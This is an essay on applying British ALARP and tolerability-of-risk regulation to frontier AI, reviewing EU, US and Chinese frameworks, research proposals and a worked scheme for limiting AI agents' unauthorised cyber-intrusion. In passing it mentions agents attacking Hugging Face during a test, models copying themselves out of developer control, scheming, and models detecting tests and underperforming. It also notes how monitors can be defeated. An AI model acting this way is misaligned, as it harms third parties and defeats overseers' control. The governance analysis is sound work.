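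The two lines create three zones. Developers may routinely deploy a model in the green zone, as long as they keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they must add stronger safeguards and control who uses the model and how. If a model is in the red zone, they must suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested recent models that summer and placed none in the red zone. Most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

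Developers have to act in the yellow zone as well as at the red line, which partly answers the ceiling-as-floor objection. But the zones specify which measures a developer should adopt on entering them, whereas ALARP requires a dutyholder to keep looking for more. Suppose a model is in the yellow zone with its stronger safeguards in place, and somebody invents a much better filter. A British dutyholder would have to install the filter unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. The Chinese framework is voluntary, so a developer answers only to itself in any zone.

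Researchers elsewhere have designed tolerability regions for AI that borrow more directly from HSE.

### What the law requires

Some of these documents now have legal consequences. The table compares each instrument with a British nuclear licence on five questions.

| Instrument | Is there an upper limit? | Is there a duty below it? | Must the developer prove its case? | Can a regulator refuse? | Is there a sanction? |
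|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licence | Yes, mostly as guidance | Yes, ALARP | Yes | Yes | Fines, prison, closure |
| Seoul commitments | Each company sets its own | Best practice only | No | No | None |
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | Each company sets its own | A safety margin | In part | Not in advance | Fines, restriction, recall |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Yes, as far as technically feasible | In part | Rarely in advance | Fines, withdrawal |
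| California's frontier law | No | Only what the company has promised | No | No | Up to $1 million a violation |
| New York's frontier law | No | Publishing and reporting | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and audit | No | No | None |
| Shanghai framework | Yes, red lines | Yes, in the yellow zone | No | No | None |

The European Union comes closest to specifying in full what developers must do below the limit. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but doesn't say how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice does so for companies that sign it, and signing is one way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, generally as measurable tiers of capability, and add a safety margin in case its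 tests or safeguards prove worse than expected. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or withhold the model.

The signatory must submit to the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements. Officials can then see where the company has drawn the line and why, and the Code's main strength is that they can challenge that choice. The margin requires the company to stay some distance below the line, but the company has no general obligation to go further. If it chose a lenient criterion, it would have little left to do.

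Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble HSE's prohibition notices more than ONR's licences, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Customers may therefore have been using a model for months before officials act.

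The AI Act sets a stricter test for a different group of products. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The wording resembles the EU's rule for medical devices and doesn't mention cost. A company that makes recruitment software could not leave out a feasible check for bias just because it was somewhat expensive. So a duty to reduce risk below an acceptable level already exists in AI law, at least on paper. But it does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The EU has also postponed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

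American state laws focus on disclosure. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable, though for the largest developers a fine of that size is closer to Holmes's tax than to a deterrent. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken its promises, since a firm that wrote "we will pause" would be easier to fine than one that wrote "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

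Illinois and New York have passed frontier AI laws too. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't set a level of risk or require anyone to get below one.

The White House Accord of September 2026 legally requires even less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, appoint outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for them. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own rules, which would be useful to know, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit for the auditor to check.

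Companies now have to reconcile several of these instruments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements. That is probably true, and it shows how much of what happens below the limit depends on the company.

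### A proposal for shared thresholds

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide standards. *People must remain in control of the future* argued that there should be limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and cited the cost of its own pause in September.

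A requirement to demonstrate safeguards would put the burden of proof on the developer, as section 40 does in Britain. The proposal doesn't say who would judge the demonstration. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as somebody choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute within one company. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that figures from different laboratories are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more dangerous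 while staying above the perplexity that triggers a review. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI published.

The proposal also treats progress in safety differently from ALARP. OpenAI says that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, allowing more capable systems. The British duty requires an operator to install a better safeguard, which lowers the risk, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let developers use the safeguard to justify building something more powerful, which might leave the risk unchanged. The developer would never have to show that it could not reasonably have made the existing model safer first. HSE does allow people to take risks for benefits, however, and a more capable model may well be worth having.

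## Proposals to apply the three regions and ALARP to AI

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to apply risk limits from older industries to AI. Most adopt an upper limit on risk, but fewer adopt the duty to keep reducing risk below that limit, and those that do usually describe it briefly.

### Two thresholds with ALARP between them

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an early and clear account of ALARP as an option for AI. It considers a company deciding whether to begin a large training run or release a model. In the simplest arrangement, the company has one risk threshold. If its estimate of the risk is above the threshold, it adds safeguards of its choice until the estimate falls below, and then goes ahead.

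Many industries instead use two thresholds, as in HSE's triangle. Between them, a company must keep the risk ALARP. Below the lower one, it may proceed without more safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators could replace the ALARP duty with a different test, such as requiring the best available technology or the consent of the people at risk.

Having two thresholds also keeps the cost of safeguards from affecting the upper limit. A regulator with only one threshold who thinks safeguards are expensive has to loosen that limit. With two, a company above the upper threshold cannot use expense as a reason to omit safeguards, and a company below it can do so only if the expense is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

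The version of this scheme that Koessler and colleagues describe is weaker than British law for low risks, because the duty to reduce risk ends at the lower threshold, whereas the British duty continues below that level. A developer could therefore stop reducing risk at the threshold, as British employers could once stop reducing exposure at an occupational exposure standard.

Koessler and colleagues also give Britain's nuclear limits as the risk of death "per plant-year", whereas ONR applies them to one person's yearly risk from a whole site. The difference would matter for AI because a limit on each model would let a company with ten models impose ten times as much risk as a company with one. They do recognise the general problem, and say that a limit covering fewer dangers should be stricter. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris,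 toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three replaced them, which left the total about the same.

They present the two-threshold scheme as an option for regulators but do not recommend it. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than estimates of risk. A risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. Crossing one might require a company to run deeper tests, or to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the project. They credit ALARP with encouraging continuous risk reduction, but also report complaints that it is vague, makes people harmfully cautious and stifles innovation.

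### Spending risk up to a limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for turning an upper limit into daily practice, but its main steps include no ALARP duty. It begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. It then translates the tolerance into key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model might be, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Most of the team works at SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers also scored the companies' safety frameworks.

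In one hypothetical example, a developer must meet a specified standard of protection against model theft once its model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Experts in the example have judged that this standard keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. If the developer cannot meet the standard, it must pause development until it can.

The tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest AI risks, so a developer can often adjust only the model's capabilities. A firm tolerance would then work mostly by limiting those capabilities.

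Under the proposal, the tolerance works like a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 per cent yearly chance of serious economic damage and a company's models account for 0.4 per cent. The company could use the remaining 0.6 per cent to make its models better at coding, which also makes them better at hacking. A British dutyholder would first have to cut the 0.4 per cent as far as was reasonably practicable. Treating unused risk as something to use is very close to what the ceiling-as-floor objection predicts, although a numerical tolerance would still be firmer than the limits companies have now.

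A regulator could add ALARP to this plan without changing the rest of it. The control indicator would become a minimum, and developers that could cheaply do better would have to do so. The regulator would also need to choose the tolerance carefully. Campos and colleagues give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If such damage killed 50 people, HSE's limit would be 1 in 5,000 a year, 500 times stricter.

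### Stopping well short of the danger

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that developers leave a safety margin below the limit. They define intolerable risk more broadly than HSE does, including harm to human rights, large-scale discrimination and mass unemployment as well as deaths. They revised their proposals after a workshop with people from industry, government, universities and civil society.

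They recommend a margin of safety because nobody can estimate these risks well. For a red line on self-replication, for example, they want the threshold set several levels before a model can do it. For models whose weights a developer intends to publish, which anyone can then modify, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also want some thresholds to ignore safeguards, because users can get round almost all safeguards, so a developer could not meet those thresholds by promising a better filter.

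Raman and colleagues come close to proposing a duty below the threshold in their advice on small increases in capability. They say that a small increase should lead to wider or deeper testing, and that developers should invest enough in safeguards before the increase becomes substantial. They would not forbid small increases, because a limit on anything detectable would punish developers for measuring carefully. They give no standard for how much testing or investment is enough, so a developer might run one more evaluation and claim to have complied. ALARP would fill that gap by requiring the developer to explain why it had rejected the next safeguard.

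Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks absolute and say that no benefit would justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. For the risks that lead up to these, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing harms against benefits. HSE similarly separates its top region from the two below. Raman and colleagues say they do not draw the red lines themselves, and they leave regulators to decide how much risk society will bear.

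### Who would set the lines

All three groups think that public authorities should have the main say. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set them through a democratic process, and point to American aviation, where the regulator, not the airlines, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until AI has such a regulator, they want developers to consult the public and then publish their own tolerances. A developer that departed significantly from the norms of other industries would have to justify the difference, perhaps with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

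The Berkeley researchers distrust self-regulation more. They cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also point out that a rich country might repair damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic for a poor one. A threshold written by an American company for its customers worldwide would therefore set the tolerable risk for people who had no say in it.

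Copying another industry's numbers would not settle where to set the limits for AI. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1 million, depending on the industry and the country.

These recommendations have no legal force. The companies' practice also remains inconsistent, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues published in April 2026. Some developers stop when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others use the threshold to decide which safeguards to add, and many leave no margin for error. The survey describes the three regions of ALARP as an established way to sort risks. It deliberately offers no solutions and leaves open how regulators, standards bodies and developers could apply their criteria more consistently.

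Ziosi and colleagues also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In some industries, a company may offset an increase in one risk with an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might argue that its model prevents more cyberattacks than it causes. Under HSE's framework, the developer could not use that argument to justify a risk in the unacceptable region and would have to remove the dangerous function or withdraw the model.

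None of these proposals connects ALARP with a red line agreed between countries. Koessler and colleagues write about companies and their regulators. The Berkeley researchers discuss red lines but do not include ALARP in their recommendations.

### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) come to AI from work on aircraft and other critical systems, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they raise a more basic concern, that the people designing AI safety frameworks have not sufficiently worked out which risks are tolerable. They ask who decides this, and in what circumstances.

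The harm a system can do depends on where it is used. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aeroplane. The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know where customers will use it. The same model might summarise recipes for one customer and control a company's network for another, so a regulator could hardly call the model itself tolerable. The regulator would have to place each kind of use in one of the three regions, or judge the model by the most dangerous use it allowed.

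Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise developers for relying on adjusting the model to make it safe, which they compare to the fox guarding the henhouse. Engineers who cannot fully trust a component usually put a separate, simpler device around it. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system only has to measure a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, rather than model everything in the core.

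*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York, invokes ALARP directly. It argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Researchers typically argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. A maker of aircraft engines also has to show that it made careful decisions throughout the design, and it keeps the case up to date until the engine leaves service.

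Feakins and colleagues use ALARP to address a problem with extreme harms. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and no developer could ever justify releasing it. They say that ALARP eases this problem because it lets a "risk owner" deploy a system when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

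ALARP does not solve the puzzle as stated. If the harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its chance has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard, including the most effective one, which is not to release the model.

The test works when the harm is finite. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, the value of preventing each death is £2 million, and a safeguard cuts the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in a million. The benefit is 1,000,000 × £2 million ÷ 1,000,000 = £2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £20 million on the safeguard. British regulators avoid the infinite case partly by ruling out some risks before anyone weighs costs, but Feakins and colleagues mention no upper limit on tolerable risk in this passage.

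They would also give the risk owner more freedom than British practice allows. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reduced the risk of scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer may accept the remaining risk. In the nuclear industry, the operator would have to convince ONR that the next reduction was not worth its cost.

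### Borrowed words and weaker limits

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers use the language of safety in ways that undermine it. They trace today's risk thresholds to the Cold War, when the first analyses of nuclear systems established levels of risk that society would accept. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI. In the absence of an agreement, Khlaaf and Myers West argue, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with poorly defined alternatives, appealing to an arms race and to speculative dangers to humanity.

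The paper's main concern is military use. It argues that the new vocabulary lets developers offer general-purpose models for defence work even though those models would fail the tests other defence systems have to pass. It calls on regulators to hold the models to existing thresholds.

The criticism by Khlaaf and Myers West reflects a disagreement about where AI limits should come from. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, and they accept that greater benefits could justify a less strict limit. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably see this as an invitation to weaken the limit, since developers can always promise enormous benefits. Campos and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring developers to explain any departure from other industries' norms.

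Developers could abuse ALARP in the same way if they applied it themselves. A company could say that a safeguard was grossly disproportionate because a rival would overtake it while it put the safeguard in place. A developer that used the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" without HSE's rules about which costs count, or without a regulator to apply them, would be doing what Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

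Arguments that treat the older thresholds as the product of democratic choice are weaker. HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already faced, and only its Canvey Island limit came from a decision by ministers. Several of the AI proposals would also tighten current practice. The Berkeley researchers want regulators to set the thresholds, and to set them earlier than the companies do.

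### A layered scheme for one hazard

The scheme in the table is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of these authors has proposed it. It covers a single hazard, an AI agent that attacks outside computers without authorisation. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this hazard is real.

| Layer | What the developer must do |
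|---|---|
| Prohibited event | Never let an agent enter or disrupt an outside computer without the owner's consent, whatever the benefit |
| Upper boundary | Stop running agents if it expects more than one such breach in 10 years |
| Duty beneath the boundary | Add every further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate |
| Evidence | Keep a safety case from design to retirement, and include the safeguards it rejected |
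| Review trigger | Review the case after a new model or tool, an attempted breach or the arrival of a better safeguard, and at least every six months |
| Lower boundary | Expect routine scrutiny to end at one breach in 1,000 years, but keep following good practice and adopting cheap improvements |

The ban applies to an event that the computer's owner can usually prove. It would not stop a company from using an agent to test its own defences. Raman and colleagues support a limit in this area but base it on a model's abilities. Their cyber threshold covers models that can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or that put previously safe targets in danger. Their autonomy threshold includes models that can copy themselves out of their developer's control. A model might cross both thresholds without attacking anyone, and a much weaker agent might still break into a badly protected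 server.

The scheme also needs an upper boundary because a ban on the event cannot stop a reckless developer that has been lucky so far. The boundary requires the developer to show in advance that a breach is unlikely. If a breach then happens, the developer cannot defend itself with that low estimate, because the ban is absolute, like Britain's radiation dose limits. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both support a boundary that combines likelihood with harm, but neither gives a figure for this event.

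If somebody can estimate the rates, the duty below the upper boundary depends on arithmetic like HSE's. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and try to break into an outside computer once in every 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a year. If the agents' isolated workspace stops 99 of those attempts, one succeeds each year, which is ten times the upper boundary. The developer must then stop running the agents, whatever the cost, until it can bring the rate below the boundary.

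It might add a separate monitor that cuts an agent's network connection at the first sign of an attack and misses 1 attack in 20. The expected number of breaches falls to 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years, which is half the limit. A developer with only a red line and an upper boundary could stop there. Under ALARP, it would have to consider a second monitor that caught half of the remaining attacks, preventing 0.025 breaches a year. If an average breach costs its victims £10 million, the benefit is £250,000 a year. Even if the second monitor cost £1 million a year, four times its benefit, the developer would probably have to install it, because HSE has used factors of up to 10 or more for risks close to the limit.

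The calculation assumes that the workspace and the monitors fail independently. A more capable agent might defeat them all with the same trick, in which case both monitors would reduce risk much less than calculated.

Before buying a monitor, the developer should ask which tasks need a network connection and remove it from the rest. Feakins and colleagues support this order, since safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they reduce its risk. Bloomfield and Rushby support a monitor that is separate from the agent. None of the proposals gives a value for the disproportion factor for AI, and British law would not supply one either. The 1974 Act protects people's health and safety, but most intrusions damage data and businesses. Parliament would have to extend the duty and decide whether the bias towards safety should also apply to financial losses.

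The evidence requirements have the best support in the sources. The developer would need to know what the agent attempts when unrestrained. Raman and colleagues want testers to have versions of a model that do not need jailbreaking, and methods for catching a model that hides its abilities. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to check the tests and run their own. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a risk to a different assessor to discourage convenient estimates. One could estimate how often agents try to break out, another how often the workspace fails to contain them, and a third how much damage follows.

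The practice of listing rejected safeguards comes from the British nuclear industry. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in dangerous industries often have to show that they could not reasonably reduce the risk further before they go ahead. None of the AI proposals explains how a developer would show this, or requires it to list each safeguard it rejected and why. Feakins and colleagues come closest, because they want developers to keep a log of hazards and document every action taken against the remaining risks.

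Campos and colleagues recommend that developers repeat tests at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. They also recommend watching for outside changes, such as criminals making more use of language models. These triggers address rising risk, but ALARP also requires a review when safety measures become cheaper. If the price of the second monitor fell to £100,000 a year, it would cost less than its £250,000 benefit, and the developer could not justify leaving it out.

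Reviews must also cover agents that the public never sees. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and cite researchers who think there may be few rules for doing so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a duty to review agents only from their release would have come too late.

An agent that can only edit files on a computer with no outside connection would probably fall below the lower boundary. Koessler and colleagues describe such a boundary but suggest no figure for AI, and in their version the developer could stop reducing risk there. The scheme follows HSE and keeps the duty to reduce risk where reasonably practicable, so a developer that learned of a free software update closing a gap would still have to install it. The regulator would spend its time on riskier agents.

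Governments could agree on the ban internationally and leave the ALARP duty to national regulators, much as the Convention on Nuclear Safety lets each country set its own limits. But an AI agent running in one country can attack a hospital in another. Koessler and colleagues accept that an AI threshold may have to count harm anywhere in the world. They do not say whether the regulator in the developer's country or the victim's country should decide if the developer has done enough to reduce the risk.

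## Whether AI risks can be placed in the three regions

A developer can count how often its agents try to break into other computers, so it can at least attempt to place that hazard in one of the three regions. The dangers that worry campaigners most are harder to place because they have never happened, they could kill far more people than any chemical plant could, and some depend on what criminals or rival companies do.

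### Two limits for one catastrophe

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Multiplying 50 deaths by that frequency gives an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Analysts often extend the limit to larger disasters by keeping this product at 0.01.

For a disaster that killed a million people, the limit would then be 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million a year. For one that killed all eight billion people alive, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is an average of once in more than 50 times the age of the universe.

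The limit on individual risk is much looser when applied to extinction. HSE allows a member of the public to bear a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If an event would kill everybody, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A developer could therefore impose a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction and stay within the individual limit. That is 80 million times what the extended societal limit allows, and over a century it adds up to about 1 per cent.

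The answers differ because the societal criterion adds the deaths together, while the individual limit does not depend on how many others would die at the same time. If an accident would certainly kill everyone exposed to it, the two limits are equal when 100 people are exposed. Above that number, the gap grows in proportion to the number exposed.

HSE confines the 50-death criterion to major industrial sites and similar activities, and does not endorse extending it this far. It refers readers elsewhere for ways to extrapolate. Keeping expected deaths constant is only one option. A regulator who thought that people dread one huge disaster more than many small ones would lower the limit faster as the number of deaths rises.

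American dam engineers do keep expected deaths constant, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects safety limits from many industries. The author used a language model for the research, so the figures need checking against the original codes. The post concludes that many people are too comfortable with odds of extinction far above the limits that protect individuals. This holds even on the laxer of the two answers, because a 1 per cent chance of extinction in a year is 100 times the limit for one member of the public.

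Neither number would work as a test. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an accident happens less than once in 1,000 years, operators need about 3,000 years of accident-free operation. Three hundred similar plants could accumulate that much operation in a decade. For a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, they would need 300 million years.

HSE also accepts that society may refuse to run a risk because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". A regulator could therefore put a system capable of causing extinction in the unacceptable region without estimating a frequency. The regulator would still need a way to decide which dangers to take seriously, because people can imagine a route to disaster from almost any technology.

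### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment. Good reason can mean that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or that a sound theory explains how the harm would happen.

As the likelihood of an event becomes harder to estimate, officials give more weight to its consequences, and in the extreme case they assume that it will happen. When the consequences are uncertain, officials assume specific ones. For example, they might control a suspected carcinogen as if it were known to cause cancer. They work from credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain they are.

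Under this procedure, if a developer's tests cannot settle whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer assumes that it would and chooses safeguards on that basis. Companies have sometimes done this voluntarily. Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although the company said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

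The procedure fits poorly with ALARP's comparison of costs and risk reduction. If a developer assumes that a catastrophe will happen, almost no safeguard that might prevent it is too expensive, and the surest safeguard is to keep the model off the market. HSE says that the bias towards safety should reflect a proper judgement of how much caution the circumstances need, and it considers a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risk. A regulator that assumes the worst possible case might ban a model that it would permit under strict controls if it assumed the most likely bad case. Much therefore depends on who picks the scenario, and AI companies currently pick it themselves.

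More testing would not necessarily help. HSE points out that inspecting a component often gives engineers a better idea of when it might fail, but does not make it less likely to fail unless somebody repairs it. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. Such a search is weaker evidence when an AI model may detect that it is being tested and underperform.

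The uncertainty will probably last. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's internal workings emerge from an automatic process that fits billions of numbers to data, rather than being designed by engineers, as a pump's are. Developers therefore have no blueprint from which to predict how the model will behave outside the laboratory.

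Touzet and colleagues compared five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them combine guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. An aircraft designer, for instance, might have to show that no single broken part can bring the plane down, and separately estimate how often several parts will fail together. The gravest dangers call for guarantees, which AI developers cannot yet give. The paper therefore recommends research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

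### An attempt to put a figure on the harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own thresholds are hard to compare. One of the four authors works at CeSIA, which helps manage the Global Call. For misuse, they calculated expected harm by multiplying the yearly number of attacks of each kind by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the average damage. They then subtracted the harm that would happen without AI and adjusted the result for how openly the company releases the model.

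For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that each success costs $4 million. In their estimate, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 10 per cent, or 5,000 attempts, and 60 per cent of these succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. The 60 per cent comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten tries.

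The ten kinds of attack added up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use the model. The figure used for comparison, $1 billion, comes from California's legal definition of a catastrophe.

| How the company releases the model | Estimated extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can copy and modify | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
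| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to get below $1 billion.

The precision is misleading, as Anterola and colleagues admit. They started from an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime damage, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the numbers for each kind of attack so that the total came to $500 billion, and they had no source for the effect of each release method. A second way of calculating the 60 per cent success rate gave 8.4 per cent. They also did not account for how AI helps defenders.

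They make only one firm claim, that public access exceeds $1 billion whichever baseline is right. Even that depends on how many extra attempted attacks they assume AI would cause. If it caused only a hundredth as many, the figure would be about $0.7 billion.

About 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other crimes that need little skill. The Californian figure applies to a single incident, whereas this total is mostly small thefts spread over a year. A limit on large accidents, such as the 50-death criterion, would exclude almost all of it.

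Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a cyber threshold based on capability rather than money. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack, even occasionally, within a fixed computing budget. This threshold identifies a hazard but does not establish how large the risk is.

The paper could not set a threshold for biological weapons and could only specify what evidence one would need. Analysts of cybercrime can correct a bad estimate against records of past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. Nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the death toll, so experts have to guess all three and cannot check their guesses. The available tests measure knowledge better than practical laboratory skill, and no test that covers the whole process is both standardised and independently checked.

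For AI systems that speed up AI research, they dropped expected harm as the measure and proposed a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.7 times its earlier trend. A regulator might use such a figure to start a review, but it could not use it to place a risk in one of the three regions, because the figure measures speed.

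### What a risk model can and cannot show

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They aimed to clarify the field's open questions, not resolve them. The participants thought many current methods may produce only a lower bound on risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways a harm could happen.

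A lower bound can show that a risk is unacceptable but not that it is tolerable. Suppose analysts model three routes to an accident that would kill 50 people and estimate the combined chance at 1 in 3,000 a year. That is above the limit, and any routes they missed would only raise the chance further. If they had calculated 1 in 20,000, the risk might look tolerable, but the missed routes could still push it over the limit.

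Most risk models also assume that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently. That is rarely true of AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Allowing for this would mean estimating how each pair of parameters is related, and a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs. Flood analysts can at least check their predictions against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way until one happens.

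Jackson and colleagues suggest using several imperfect models and looking for agreement. Two models might disagree widely about the yearly damage yet agree that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. Such agreement helps with ALARP more than with placing risks in the regions, because a developer can rank its safeguards without knowing exactly how large the risk is. But to refuse the next safeguard, the developer must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which requires at least a rough estimate of the benefit.

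### Harm that somebody intends

Frequencies describe accidents such as leaks from corroded pipes well because nobody chooses where they happen. For sabotage, where an adversary chooses the target, ONR judges the threat qualitatively instead of using the tolerability framework.

The frequency of common crime is easier to estimate than that of sabotage. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues. Each fraud was deliberate, but so many people attempt fraud that an analyst can estimate next year's total much as an insurer estimates burglaries. An analyst cannot estimate a yearly rate in this way for an attack that a terrorist group might attempt only once.

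Even for crime, past rates may be a poor guide because attackers change their methods when defences improve. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one attack against one set of defences. A safeguard may also stop some attackers far more effectively than others. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers cuts low-skilled criminals' access to 0.1 per cent of the public level, but cuts hostile states' access only to 9 per cent, because a state can pose as a legitimate business. Vetting could therefore prevent most attacks but leave much of the danger from the worst ones.

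A regulator could still follow ONR's example and judge such threats without a number, then require good practice and any further reasonable precautions.

### The baseline for marginal risk

Companies that measure marginal risk have to decide what to compare a new model with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline.

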